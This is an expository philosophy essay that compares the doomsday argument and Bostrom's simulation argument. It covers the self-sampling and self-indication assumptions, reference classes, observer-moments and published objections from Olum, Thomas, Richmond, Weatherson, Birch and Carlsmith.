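# The simulation argument, the doomsday argument and anthropic reasoning

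## The two arguments and the reasoning they share

The doomsday argument and the simulation argument are both probabilistic arguments about the future of humanity. According to the doomsday argument, which goes back to the cosmologist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, we should expect humanity to end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because we come so early among all the people who would live if it lasted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He concluded that either almost no civilisations at our level reach technological maturity, or almost no mature civilisations simulate people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

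Both arguments use anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that evidence turns up only where there is an observer to find it. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces the idea with a fishing net. If fish under six inches slip through the net, a catch of a hundred longer fish is no evidence about the smallest fish in the pond. The need for an observer can filter evidence in the same way. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must come from a planet where it did, even if such planets are extremely rare. Earth's example is therefore little evidence that intelligent life evolves easily, as long as the hypothesis that it rarely evolves also predicts it somewhere. Bostrom's aim in the book is to work out how to reason when you suspect such a filter.

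### Beliefs about which observer you are

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. In an example from Bostrom's 2003 paper, x% of people carry a certain DNA sequence that isn't correlated with any trait you could observe. If you have never had a genetic test, your credence (your degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that you carry the sequence should be x%. The carriers differ from you in many ways, but none of those differences bears on who carries the sequence. You know what share of people carry it, but not whether you are one of them.

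The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, extends this habit of thought into a rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a sample, and philosophers disagree about who belongs in it. SSA is a rule for setting the probability that you would find yourself in a particular situation, given a hypothesis about what the world is like. Using it doesn't require believing that a real lottery placed you in your body.

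SSA raises harder questions when the number of observers is uncertain. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) discusses a case in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms.

Under SSA alone, your credence in heads starts at one half because the coin is fair. You then look at the door and find that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so your credence in heads should rise to about 99%.

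The self-indication assumption, or SIA, gives a different answer. Under SIA, you should take your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to how many there are. Tails means a hundred times as many people, so before you look at the door you should be about 99% confident of tails. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor of a hundred, which brings your confidence in heads to one half.

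Bostrom named both assumptions, and *Anthropic Bias* compares them on coin tosses much like this one. He rejects SIA, mainly because it favours populous worlds. He adopts SSA as a working principle, which he later revises. His main scientific reason for wanting a principle like SSA comes from cosmology, not from the doomsday argument. In a large enough universe, chance will produce every possible observation somewhere; a black hole could in principle emit a brain with a false memory of reading an instrument. Suppose a theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin, when astronomers measure about 2.7. If the universe is vast, that theory also implies that somebody, somewhere, will observe 2.7, so the mere fact that someone did cannot count against it.

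Astronomers can test such theories, so their reasoning must rely on a further premise, and Bostrom proposes SSA. If the true temperature were 3.1, only a tiny minority of deluded or oddly placed observers would read 2.7, and a random observer should not expect to be one of them. Anyone who rejects SSA because of the doomsday argument needs another way to explain how observations can test these theories.

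### The doomsday calculation

Carter never published the argument; Leslie was the first to do so, in 1989. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) gives a worked version. Suppose for simplicity that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. You have thought about nuclear war, asteroids and other risks, and you are fairly hopeful, so you give the smaller total a credence of 5%.

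Now bring in your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Say it is about 100 billion. (Bostrom used 60 billion, but any figure below 200 billion gives the same answer.) Take all humans as the reference class. By SSA, your chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. The rank is therefore 1,000 times likelier on the smaller total. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

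P(small total | your rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

A 5% credence in the smaller total has become 98%, and you have learned nothing new about asteroids or bombs.

The 98% depends on the credence you start with, because the argument only supplies a shift from that starting point. Someone whose starting credence in the smaller total was one in a million would finish at about one in a thousand. A total of 200 billion also doesn't imply a date, since how soon it is reached depends on how fast people are born.

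The astrophysicist Richard Gott, who arrived at a doomsday argument independently, was less careful. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random point in its lifetime, so we can be 95% confident that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Given 60 billion human births so far, this predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Bostrom objects that this leaves out everything else we know. A terrorist with a truck full of explosives and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how much longer it will stand. Leslie's version avoids this objection because it includes such knowledge in the starting credence.

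A more basic worry is that you know which century you live in, so it is unclear how you could be a random sample of all humans, past and future. Bostrom replies with the example of an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with even odds. You draw ball number 7. The ball is still a random draw after you look at its number, and the number is what lets you conclude that the urn almost certainly holds ten. The comparison explains what the doomsday argument requires, but it doesn't settle whether we are entitled to it, because someone actually drew the ball at random, whereas under SSA we have to assume the randomness in our own case.

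### How SIA cancels the shift

In the same example, SIA cancels the increase in your credence in the smaller total. Under SIA, you weight each total by the number of people it contains before you consider your birth rank. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so your credence in the smaller one drops from 5% to about 0.005%. Your birth rank then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, which returns your credence to 5%. Olum shows that the cancellation is exact for any pair of totals and any starting credence. The chance of having a given rank is one divided by the total number of people, and SIA multiplies by that same total, so the two factors cancel.

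Olum credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first discussing the idea that you are more likely to find yourself in a long-lived species. But Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, opposes the doomsday argument on a different basis. He argues that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already take into account that we live now. If you forgot the date, your estimate should change drastically, then change back when you learned the date again. He says explicitly that this argument does not depend on SIA, though both leave the 5% estimate unchanged.

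Olum's defence of SIA depends on treating people who might have existed in the same way as people who do. He points out that if God had created both sets of rooms, everyone would agree that you should at first expect to be in the larger set, and that learning your room number is in the first ten would make the two sets equally likely. The dispute arises only because one of the sets is never created.

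He replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers and fills ten rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks people at random, being picked is strong evidence for tails, and then learning that your room is among the first ten brings the odds back to even. If she has promised you a place whichever way the coin falls, being there is no evidence either way, and the low room number makes heads 99% likely. Both camps accept these calculations but disagree about which set-up resembles coming into existence. Olum thinks it is the random draw, because the other way of reasoning assumes that you were bound to exist whatever happened. Bostrom answers that volunteers can find out that they were not picked, but nobody can find out that they do not exist. Since only actual observers ever treat themselves as samples, he sees no reason to draw the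 sample from a pool of possible ones.

### The simulation argument

The simulation argument assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. Bostrom takes this premise from the philosophy of mind as given. Readers who reject it can reject the argument, because without it a simulation has no conscious inhabitants to count.

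The next premise concerns computing power. Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman when it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and available resources allow. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of a people like ours, with conscious inhabitants. To estimate the computation required, Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by fifty years of life each and by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and arrives at between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. (The product is actually about ten times larger, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Simulating the surroundings adds little, since the computer has to fill in only what the inhabitants would notice. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second using designs that engineers can already describe. Even at the top of the corrected range,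 it could run tens of thousands of complete human histories every second.

The rest is counting. Bostrom defines four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
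- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

They are related as follows:

f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N_I) / (f_P · f_I · N_I + 1)

The product f_P · f_I · N_I is the average number of simulated histories per real history, and the 1 in the denominator represents the real history itself. The number of people in a history cancels because Bostrom counts as many people in an ancestor-simulation as in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

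Suppose that only 1% of civilisations mature, that only 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million. Then there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100, simulated histories for every real one. So f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%, even with two quite pessimistic guesses.

For f_sim to be as low as one half, f_P · f_I must be as small as 1/N_I. If N_I is a trillion, f_P and f_I must multiply to a trillionth, so at least one of them is no bigger than a millionth. The larger N_I gets, the closer to zero one of the fractions has to be. This leaves three alternatives, or horns. On the first, f_P is close to zero, and almost no civilisations become posthuman. On the second, f_I is close to zero, and almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations. On the third, neither fraction is close to zero, so f_sim is close to one, and almost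 all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Each horn is a fairly strong claim. The first requires almost all civilisations to fail to reach a posthuman stage, though they need not go extinct soon, or at all, since they might collapse and never recover. The second requires advanced civilisations everywhere to converge on running almost no ancestor simulations. They might share a moral objection to creating people who suffer, but Bostrom notes that each civilisation would also have to stop its wealthy dissenters. Alternatively, almost all posthumans might lose interest in running such simulations.

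### Where self-location comes in

The three-way conclusion is a claim about the world that follows from arithmetic and the premises about consciousness and computing power. The derivation doesn't depend on who you are, so a being outside our universe could check it.

Self-locating belief enters the simulation argument only at a later step, from "almost all people like us live in simulations" to "I probably live in one". Bostrom supports that step with what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about which kind you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x. The reasoning is the same as in the DNA case, with living in a simulation in place of having the hidden sequence. He adds that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins. Bostrom thinks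 this principle does not commit you to the reasoning behind the doomsday argument, but this is disputed.

Bostrom sometimes runs the two steps together. The abstract of the 2003 paper gives the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", while the conclusion gives it as a statement about the fraction of people who do. The difference matters because you could accept all the arithmetic and still reject the indifference principle. The third alternative would then be a startling fact about the universe, but it wouldn't change your opinion of your own situation.

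Bostrom defends the disjunction, not the claim that we are simulated. Given how little we know, he suggests dividing one's credence "roughly evenly" among the three horns, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one in three. The even split is a judgement and does not follow from the formula. He adds that if we ran ancestor-simulations of our own, that would be strong evidence against the first two horns, and we would have to conclude that we are simulated.

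## Do the two arguments stand or fall together?

Many people who meet the doomsday argument feel sure it contains a mistake, even if they can't find it. If the simulation argument depends on the same mistake, it fails too. Bostrom rejected this worry in 2003. He replied that the doomsday argument requires us to reason as random samples from everyone who will ever have lived, even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century, while the simulation argument's principle of bland indifference applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to.

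### Bostrom's case for separating them

The two arguments start from different knowledge. In the simulation argument, if you know that 99% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, bland indifference sets your credence that you live in one at 99%. It doesn't determine how confident you should be in that fraction. In the doomsday argument, you know your birth rank and want to learn the total number of humans. That requires a rule for how probable your rank is given each possible total, which bland indifference doesn't provide.

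So one can consistently accept one argument and reject the other. Someone who accepts SIA, for example, can cancel the doomsday shift and still keep the 99%, because SIA changes only the weights of worlds with different populations. Even *The doomsday simulation argument*, whose subtitle denies both that the end is near and that we live in a simulation, describes the simulation argument's indifference principle as weaker than the doomsday argument's.

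Bostrom supports bland indifference with the betting argument described earlier and with an argument from a limit. He considers a series of worlds in which 98% of people are simulated, then 99%, 99.9%, 99.9999% and so on. If everyone were simulated, you could deduce that you were. It would be odd for your credence to stay low throughout the series and then jump to certainty at the end. This is a good argument against a jump, but it doesn't show that your credence should equal the fraction of people who are simulated, since a credence equal to the square of that fraction would also rise smoothly to one. Bets at graded odds do support equality, because if everyone pays what they think a bet on being simulated is worth, people as a whole break even only when their credence matches the fraction.

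Bostrom defends SSA with the same two arguments, from bets and from the limiting case. In the podcast episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, he asks the cosmologist Sean Carroll to imagine a hundred cubicles with one observer in each, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. He says that if you wake up in one, your credence that it is red should be 10%. Carroll accepts this but doubts that the cubicles are a good model of the real world. This position is natural for someone who likes bland indifference but dislikes the doomsday argument, because the number of cubicles is fixed, unlike the number of future humans.

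The premises are therefore related. For a fuller defence of bland indifference, Bostrom's 2003 paper refers readers to *Anthropic Bias* and his 2001 paper on the doomsday argument, which defend a "stronger principle", SSA, that implies it. Bland indifference does not imply SSA, so the simulation argument can draw support from SSA without needing all of it. A refutation of SSA would hurt the simulation argument only if it also undermined the reasoning about the cubicles.

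### Why Bostrom doubts the doomsday argument

Bostrom accepts a form of SSA, but in *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated bibliography in the Anthropic Preprint Archive, he says he thinks the doomsday argument is not valid. Elsewhere on the page he calls it inconclusive, which fits his reasons better.

One reason comes from applying SSA to all humans in a story about Adam and Eve. They are the first two people, and if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants, which they want to avoid. Ordinary biology puts the chance of conception at one in ten. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if billions of people were going to live, they would be extraordinarily unlikely to be among the very first, so they can be almost certain that Eve won't conceive. By the same reasoning, if Adam firmly intends to have children unless a wounded deer limps past the cave in the next ten minutes,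 he should be confident that a deer will come.

SIA would remove these results, but Bostrom thinks it has a consequence that is about as bad. Suppose physicists have ruled out all but two theories, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion, and a $20,000 experiment would decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA tells them the experiment isn't worth running, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

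Bostrom prefers to answer the doomsday argument by narrowing the reference class, the group from which we treat ourselves as a random sample. People in the far future, if there are any, will know that humanity survived the twenty-first century, and their situation may be so different from ours that we shouldn't include them. If we leave them out, an early birth rank is no more surprising in a long history than in a short one. Bostrom regards the doomsday argument as unproven because it works only if we must include them. He doesn't claim to have shown that we must leave them out, and he tells Carroll that he isn't confident in any of the available answers.

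### Rejecting doomsday and keeping the simulation argument

Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, goes further than Bostrom. He grants that the two arguments have a similar structure, since in both you reflect on your location among a set of possibilities and reach a surprising conclusion. But he holds that they differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail. His first draft, *A note on the Simulation Argument* (2011), claimed only that the simulation argument was the better one. He has since become bolder, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a talk with Don Fallis, "Why we are almost certainly living in a simulation". Bostrom declined to answer when Carroll asked him whether we are probably living in one.

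Lewis's version of the simulation argument may differ from Bostrom's. In *Simulation Expectation*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) finds it curious that Lewis seems to treat the argument as an inference from "there are no simulations in my world" to "I'm in a simulation". Bostrom starts from the fraction of people who are simulated.

An example from Thomas shows why someone might reason as Lewis does. A civilisation at the ground level of reality runs 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the resulting 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations, and all of those 10,000 are themselves simulated. Anybody who knew the whole set-up and found no simulations in their own world could therefore be certain that their world was simulated.

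The same example casts doubt on Bostrom's claim that we would have to conclude we were simulated if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves. As Lewis points out, most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations or none, so finding many in your own world is evidence that you live at the ground level. But this evidence may be too weak to make that likely. If every world in the example has the same population, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1, and finding simulations in your world lowers them to 100 to 1.

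If Thomas has read Lewis correctly, Lewis's version of the simulation argument is closer to the doomsday argument than Bostrom's is, because in it, too, you update your beliefs on an observed fact about your own position. Lewis then can't separate the two arguments merely by saying that only one of them relies on such facts.

Thomas also rejects the doomsday argument, and *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) gives his reasons in full. He starts from the rule that your credences should usually match the chances you know about, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. If you know that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be one half, unless you have seen it land. Thomas restricts the rule to people who know where they are. He proposes that known chances fix your credence when your evidence picks out exactly one person at one time in each possible world that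 your other knowledge leaves open.

In his example, humanity is equally likely to die out early, after 100 billion people, or to last until 100 quadrillion have lived. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. By the usual doomsday reasoning, this multiplies the odds of early extinction by a million. But each world has exactly one 70 billionth person, so Thomas's rule applies once you know your rank, and your credence in early extinction should be one half.

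So before you learned your rank, you should have been a million times more confident of the long future than of the short one. Thomas accepts this because he sees little reason to worry about surprising results in a position as exotic as having essentially no idea who or when you are.

The rule also gives an answer to Sleeping Beauty, a well-known puzzle in which nobody's existence is in doubt. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, she wakes only on Monday. On tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with her memory of Monday erased. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

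Thomas first supposes that Sleeping Beauty learns it is Monday. Her evidence then fits exactly one moment whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads should be one half. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday were therefore equally likely when she woke. Thomas then supposes that she instead learns it is either heads and Monday or tails and Tuesday. Again there is one moment for each outcome, so these two possibilities were also equally likely when she woke. All three possibilities must then have had the same probability, and her credence in heads on waking should be one third.

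Dieks (2007) links the two problems in the same way. He argues that anyone who answers one third should find the doomsday argument ineffective, while anyone who answers one half should agree that doom is imminent. He thinks one half is the wrong answer.

In the doomsday case Thomas's probabilities agree with SIA's, but he thinks SIA is poorly justified. Even if each world's population were randomly selected from a stock of possible people, as Olum's comparison with volunteers suggests, you might be able to know that you exist without any evidence, and then your existence couldn't favour one hypothesis over another. Bostrom may not think this distinction matters. In the Anthropic Preprint Archive he calls Dieks "a closet supporter of SIA" because Dieks's final probabilities agree with SIA's, and he could say the same of Thomas.

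Thomas also reaches a conclusion like the presumptuous philosopher's. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the long future are a million widely scattered copies of the same 100 billion. No realistic evidence could tell you which copy you are, so you should be extremely confident that you are in the more populous world. He says he has to accept this.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of human extinction the way we know the chance of heads. Thomas replies, much as Dieks does, that our ordinary judgements of what is likely usually assume our place in history, just as known chances do. If so, the doomsday shift fails for them too. The shift would work if you meant your 5% credence in early extinction as a judgement for someone with no idea when they lived, but it is hard to see how you could have arrived at such a number. Thomas's reply seems right about the standard example,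 where the 5% is the estimate of a person of this century.

Thomas's rule also implies that you should give equal credence to any two positions within the same world that your evidence leaves open. The simulation argument requires such a principle, and *Simulation Expectation* uses one to argue that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. So Thomas can use the same account of self-location to reject the doomsday argument and defend simulation reasoning.

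### Richmond's opposite ranking

The philosopher Alasdair Richmond ranks the two arguments the other way round in *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* (2017). He holds that people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusions. He begins with a "Doomsday lottery", an argument against those conclusions that uses posterior probabilities (probabilities after taking the evidence into account). He then looks for ways to reach anti-simulation conclusions from weaker assumptions. He says his arguments need no principle of indifference, meet the requirement to use all of one's evidence, and rely on reference classes that are sturdier than Bostrom's, both in what we can know about their members and in what those members are.

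Richmond's earlier paper, *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds* (2007), helps explain the concern about evidence. It answers Timothy Chambers's parody of the doomsday argument, which is named after the bishop who dated the Creation to 4004 BC. Chambers argued that if our position is less surprising when few people come after us, it is also less surprising when few came before us, so we should suspect that humanity began recently. Richmond replies that we have evidence about the past, from archaeology and radiocarbon dating, but no "census-returns from the future". The doomsday argument builds on the evidence we have, but the parody works only if we ignore much of it.

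Richmond then offers a parody of his own. In 1714 Tobias Swinden argued that Hell is inside the Sun, which he thought large enough to hold 100 billion damned souls. About six billion people were alive on Earth when Richmond wrote. If you aren't sure which group you belong to, and you go by numbers alone, the probability that you are in Hell is about 94%. You could make this fit your experience by supposing that the damned only gradually realise where they are.

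Richmond calls this reasoning self-frustrating. If you are in Hell, many of your ordinary beliefs are false, including the belief that people die and leave this world. You would then have to be right about the sizes of the two populations while being badly deluded about where you are.

He describes the simulation argument as a probabilistically similar case, and the objection carries over to it. Our estimates of how many people a computer could simulate come from the physics and engineering of the world we see. If that world is simulated, it may be a poor guide to the computers outside it. The doomsday argument doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion doesn't affect our beliefs about the past and present. We can estimate how many humans have lived so far without first settling whether our senses deceive us.

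This objection is serious for anyone who simply asserts that most people are simulated and infers that they probably are too. It weakens Bostrom's three-way conclusion less. He can reply that if we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and we should take its implications seriously. He can add that if we are simulated, the sceptic has already conceded the point. Thomas builds a similar reply into *Simulation Expectation* by estimating the number of simulated people on the assumption that we are not among them.

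Richmond also argues that the doomsday argument needs birth ranks. Bradley Monton had tried to replace them with a property such as being alone at a particular address during a particular minute. If exactly one person has the property whether the human total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, then by SSA you are 1,000 times more likely to be that person if the total is 200 billion, and the usual shift toward the smaller total follows. Darren Bradley objected that someone in the smaller population must be certain to have the property, because otherwise learning that anyone has it would itself be evidence about the total. Having the property therefore tells you that you are among the first 200 billion people, which is information about your birth rank. Richmond agrees with Darren Bradley and adds that, without such information, Monton's reasoning would support a small past population as much as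 a small future one.

Richmond ranks the doomsday argument higher, but he thinks that anthropic reasoners can and should decline to accept either argument. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives a more general reason. No physical process assigned you to be either a real person or a simulated one with the same experiences, so, on this view, nothing rationally compels you to assign any particular credence to being simulated, and you may be confident either way. The same objection applies to the doomsday argument, so both arguments fail to compel belief. Anyone who takes this position still needs to answer Bostrom's point about testing cosmological theories.

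### Is your place in history evidence?

Much of this disagreement is about how to treat the fact that you live now. Richmond describes the doomsday argument as an attempt to explain our birth ranks by favouring the future that makes them least surprising. Thomas and Dieks hold that knowing when you live is part of the ordinary position from which you judge the future, so it leaves nothing further to explain. Bostrom treats this knowledge as evidence, but its strength depends on whether future people belong in your reference class.

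Recent work suggests that treating your place as a starting point isn't enough to stop the doomsday argument. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (this Lewis is the astronomer Geraint Lewis), describe a reasoner called Alice and include everything she knows about herself in the definition of who she is. If she has always known that she is Welsh, there is no need to pretend that she forgot it and then found out. They then ask how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that Alice exists and that she is the one selected from the population:

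P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

Suppose Alice is defined partly by her birth rank. Exactly one person has that rank whether the human total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so the first factor is the same in both cases. If the population is all humans, the second factor is one divided by the total. The smaller total therefore has the same thousandfold advantage as in the doomsday argument, even though Alice never learned her rank as new information.

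The second factor produces the shift, and Thomas's rule has no counterpart to it. Thomas thinks that once the 70 billionth person knows who she is, there is no further question of how likely she was to be that person rather than one of the others. Brewer and colleagues think that question remains, and that a larger population makes it less likely that she would be that person. The simulation argument can avoid this dispute as long as you can't tell which group you belong to. Richmond's appeal to total evidence casts doubt on that condition, since what you know about the world may already bear on whether you are simulated.

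## Who counts as an observer like us?

The conclusions of both arguments change with the reference class. The doomsday shift disappears if the class includes only people born before 2100, because the class then has about the same number of people whether the future is short or long. In the simulation argument, the fraction of people who are simulated could be close to one among everybody with roughly human experiences, but zero among people who own exactly the books you own.

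### Observer-moments

Bostrom needs a reason for leaving people of the far future out of our reference class, besides wanting to escape the doomsday argument. He offers one in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. SSA deals with ignorance about which observer you are, but you can also be ignorant about which part of your life you are in. He therefore divides lives into observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Under his strong self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with no lasting memory spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. If he knows the schedule, he should always be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room.

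Bostrom applies the new rule to the toss of a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, a machine creates one person, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone knows the set-up. They spend an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror.

Having a black beard is like having an early birth rank, because someone has a black beard however the coin lands, and heads only adds a person without one. Suppose each hour of each life counts as one observer-moment, and all the moments belong to one class. On tails, one moment in two is that of a person who knows his beard is black, compared with one in four on heads. Seeing a black beard therefore favours tails by two to one, which is a small-scale version of the doomsday shift. If the moments of people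 who know they have black beards instead form their own class, everyone in that class sees a black beard however the coin landed. Seeing one then favours neither outcome, and credence in heads stays at one half.

Bostrom had earlier argued for the two-to-one answer. In the dark, you should think that if your beard is black, tails is twice as likely as heads. By ordinary updating, you should then favour tails by two to one when you see that it is black. He now replies that you also lose a piece of information when the lights come on, because you can no longer truly think "this moment is in the first hour". Your later self is in a different position and need not use your earlier self's reference class.

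This freedom to change classes can lose you money in bets, the kind of test that Bostrom uses to defend SSA. In the dark, you would pay about 67 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on tails, with a refund if your beard turns out to be white. On seeing a black beard, you would sell the ticket for 50 cents, losing 17 cents however the coin had landed. Nobody can exploit us like this over the doomsday argument, because we were never unsure which century we live in. Still, the example counts against the idea that changing classes is harmless.

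Bostrom's claims for the remedy became more modest. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), he describes a version of SSA that "does not lead to the Doomsday argument". In the book he concludes only that we are free to reject the argument. Anyone who accepts the strange results about Adam and Eve may keep all observer-moments in a single reference class.

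He also limits how small a class can be. The smallest would contain only the moments you couldn't tell apart from your own, and using it would defeat his purpose in introducing SSA. If your class contains only people who measure the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, everyone in it does so whatever the true temperature is, and you can't use the measurement to decide between rival theories. The class must therefore include people whose observations differ from yours. Bostrom shows that you can include them and still leave out the people of the far future.

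### Identical minds and similar minds

The simulation argument has its own version of this problem in the phrase "human-type experiences". Bostrom's 2003 paper considers two cases. In the easier one, all the minds have exactly the same information and experiences as yours, so you couldn't work out which one you are from anything you notice. In the harder one, they are alike only in being typical human minds, and each has its own experiences. Bostrom thinks bland indifference applies to both, provided you have no information about which minds are simulated. The argument depends on the harder case, since posthumans who simulated their ancestors would be unlikely to reproduce anyone's experiences exactly.

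The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) doubts that the proviso works. In *Are You a Sim?*, he imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. She is almost sure that nobody else has ever had quite that experience. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't. If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans, because hardly anyone has had the experience. The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she matches her credence that she is simulated to the fraction of people who are, and does the same for being a suman, she must be at least 75% confident that she is a simulated suman. She must then be at least that confident that she never stubbed her toe in that way, even though she knows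 she did.

So indifference can't apply to every property you are unsure you have. A natural repair is to apply it only to your credences before you consider your particular evidence, and then to update. Bostrom agrees, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (2012). The simulation argument then works only if the rest of your evidence is neutral about whether you are simulated.

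Weatherson sees no good reason to think that simulated people have the same evidence as people who are not simulated. On some theories of evidence, seeing a real dagger gives you different evidence from seeing a simulated one, even if the two experiences feel the same. If we are not simulated, we may then already have evidence that we are not. He concludes that someone who knew that most people like her were simulated could still be confident that she was human without being irrational.

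Bostrom answers that where simulated people are the great majority, "illusions are ubiquitous", and we should stop trusting our senses about how we are physically made. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, makes the same point with an example. You can normally be confident that you are not a brain in a vat, but you should lose that confidence if you learn that aliens have already put most people's brains in vats while they slept. This seems a good answer to Weatherson if you know that the illusions are common, but it is less clear what to say if you only think they might be.

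The philosopher David Chalmers also replies that people in a sufficiently rich simulation do have real hands. Thomas thinks this doesn't fully answer the objection, because typical simulations may not be so rich. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless. Anyone building a simulation would be tempted to fake all that and simulate only the interesting parts. If the vast, empty universe is part of our evidence, it favours the view that we are not simulated.

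### Selective scepticism

Birch objects that Bostrom is selective about which evidence he trusts. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about the limits of computing to show that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations. But to apply bland indifference, he has to assume that our evidence doesn't tell us whether we have physical, unsimulated hands. Our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers.

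Bostrom can reply, as he could to Richmond, that either we are already simulated or our evidence about computing is sound. Birch thinks this reply is too weak to tell us how confident to be that we are simulated, and he adapts Bostrom's DNA example to show why. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be anything, so it is no longer obvious that your credence in being a carrier should be at least 60%. Likewise, we can rely on our estimate of how many people are simulated only if we are not simulated ourselves.

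A simulated person might try to work out a minimum for the power of the computers outside, since a computer must be at least as powerful as any machine it simulates. Birch replies that the simulators could convince the person that a powerful machine is possible without simulating one, just by giving them the experience of reading the evidence.

Birch makes an exception for exact duplicates. If a brain in a vat had all your experiences and evidence, you might doubt which of the two you were without doubting your physics, because both of you would hold the same beliefs about the same world. But if you knew that bananas looked a different colour to the brain in the vat, doubting which one you were would mean doubting the colour of bananas. Simulators might likewise give people misleading physics, in which case doubting whether you are simulated means doubting what you believe about the limits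 of computing. Birch's objection therefore applies to Bostrom's harder case, in which the simulated people are not exact duplicates of you.

### The books on your shelf

Carlsmith imagines a government that has always been reliable announcing that humanity will one day run a billion simulations of its own history, on computers whose power it describes. It adds that many details will be lost, and that no simulated person will have the same books on their shelves as you. If you believe all of this, you can tell that you are not simulated by looking at your bookshelf. Both claims come from the same source, so anyone who accepts the one about the computers but not the one about the books is open to Birch's charge, even though the inference seems like a cheat.

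Carlsmith uses another case to show what is wrong with the inference. Suppose you are a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like yours, including the experience of being about to press the button. He thinks you shouldn't feel sure that you are the original. Now suppose the scanner has a small fault, so the copies will see different random specks of light from yours. It would be odd to relax because of this, and then start worrying again when you found a student's note saying the scanner was fixed. The books on your shelf are a similar detail, so the fact that simulated people would have different ones shouldn't reassure you either.

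His own version of the argument leaves out the premises about computing power. It starts from prior credences, the ones you should have before you observe anything. There might be one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones, with similar people hearing similar broadcasts on all of them. Your exact experiences, including the books you see, would then be no more likely in advance to occur on the unsimulated planet than on any particular simulated one. For each planet where your bookshelf might be, there is a different possible world with the same structure. Seeing the shelf supports all these worlds equally, so you can't put all your credence in the one where the shelf is on the unsimulated planet.

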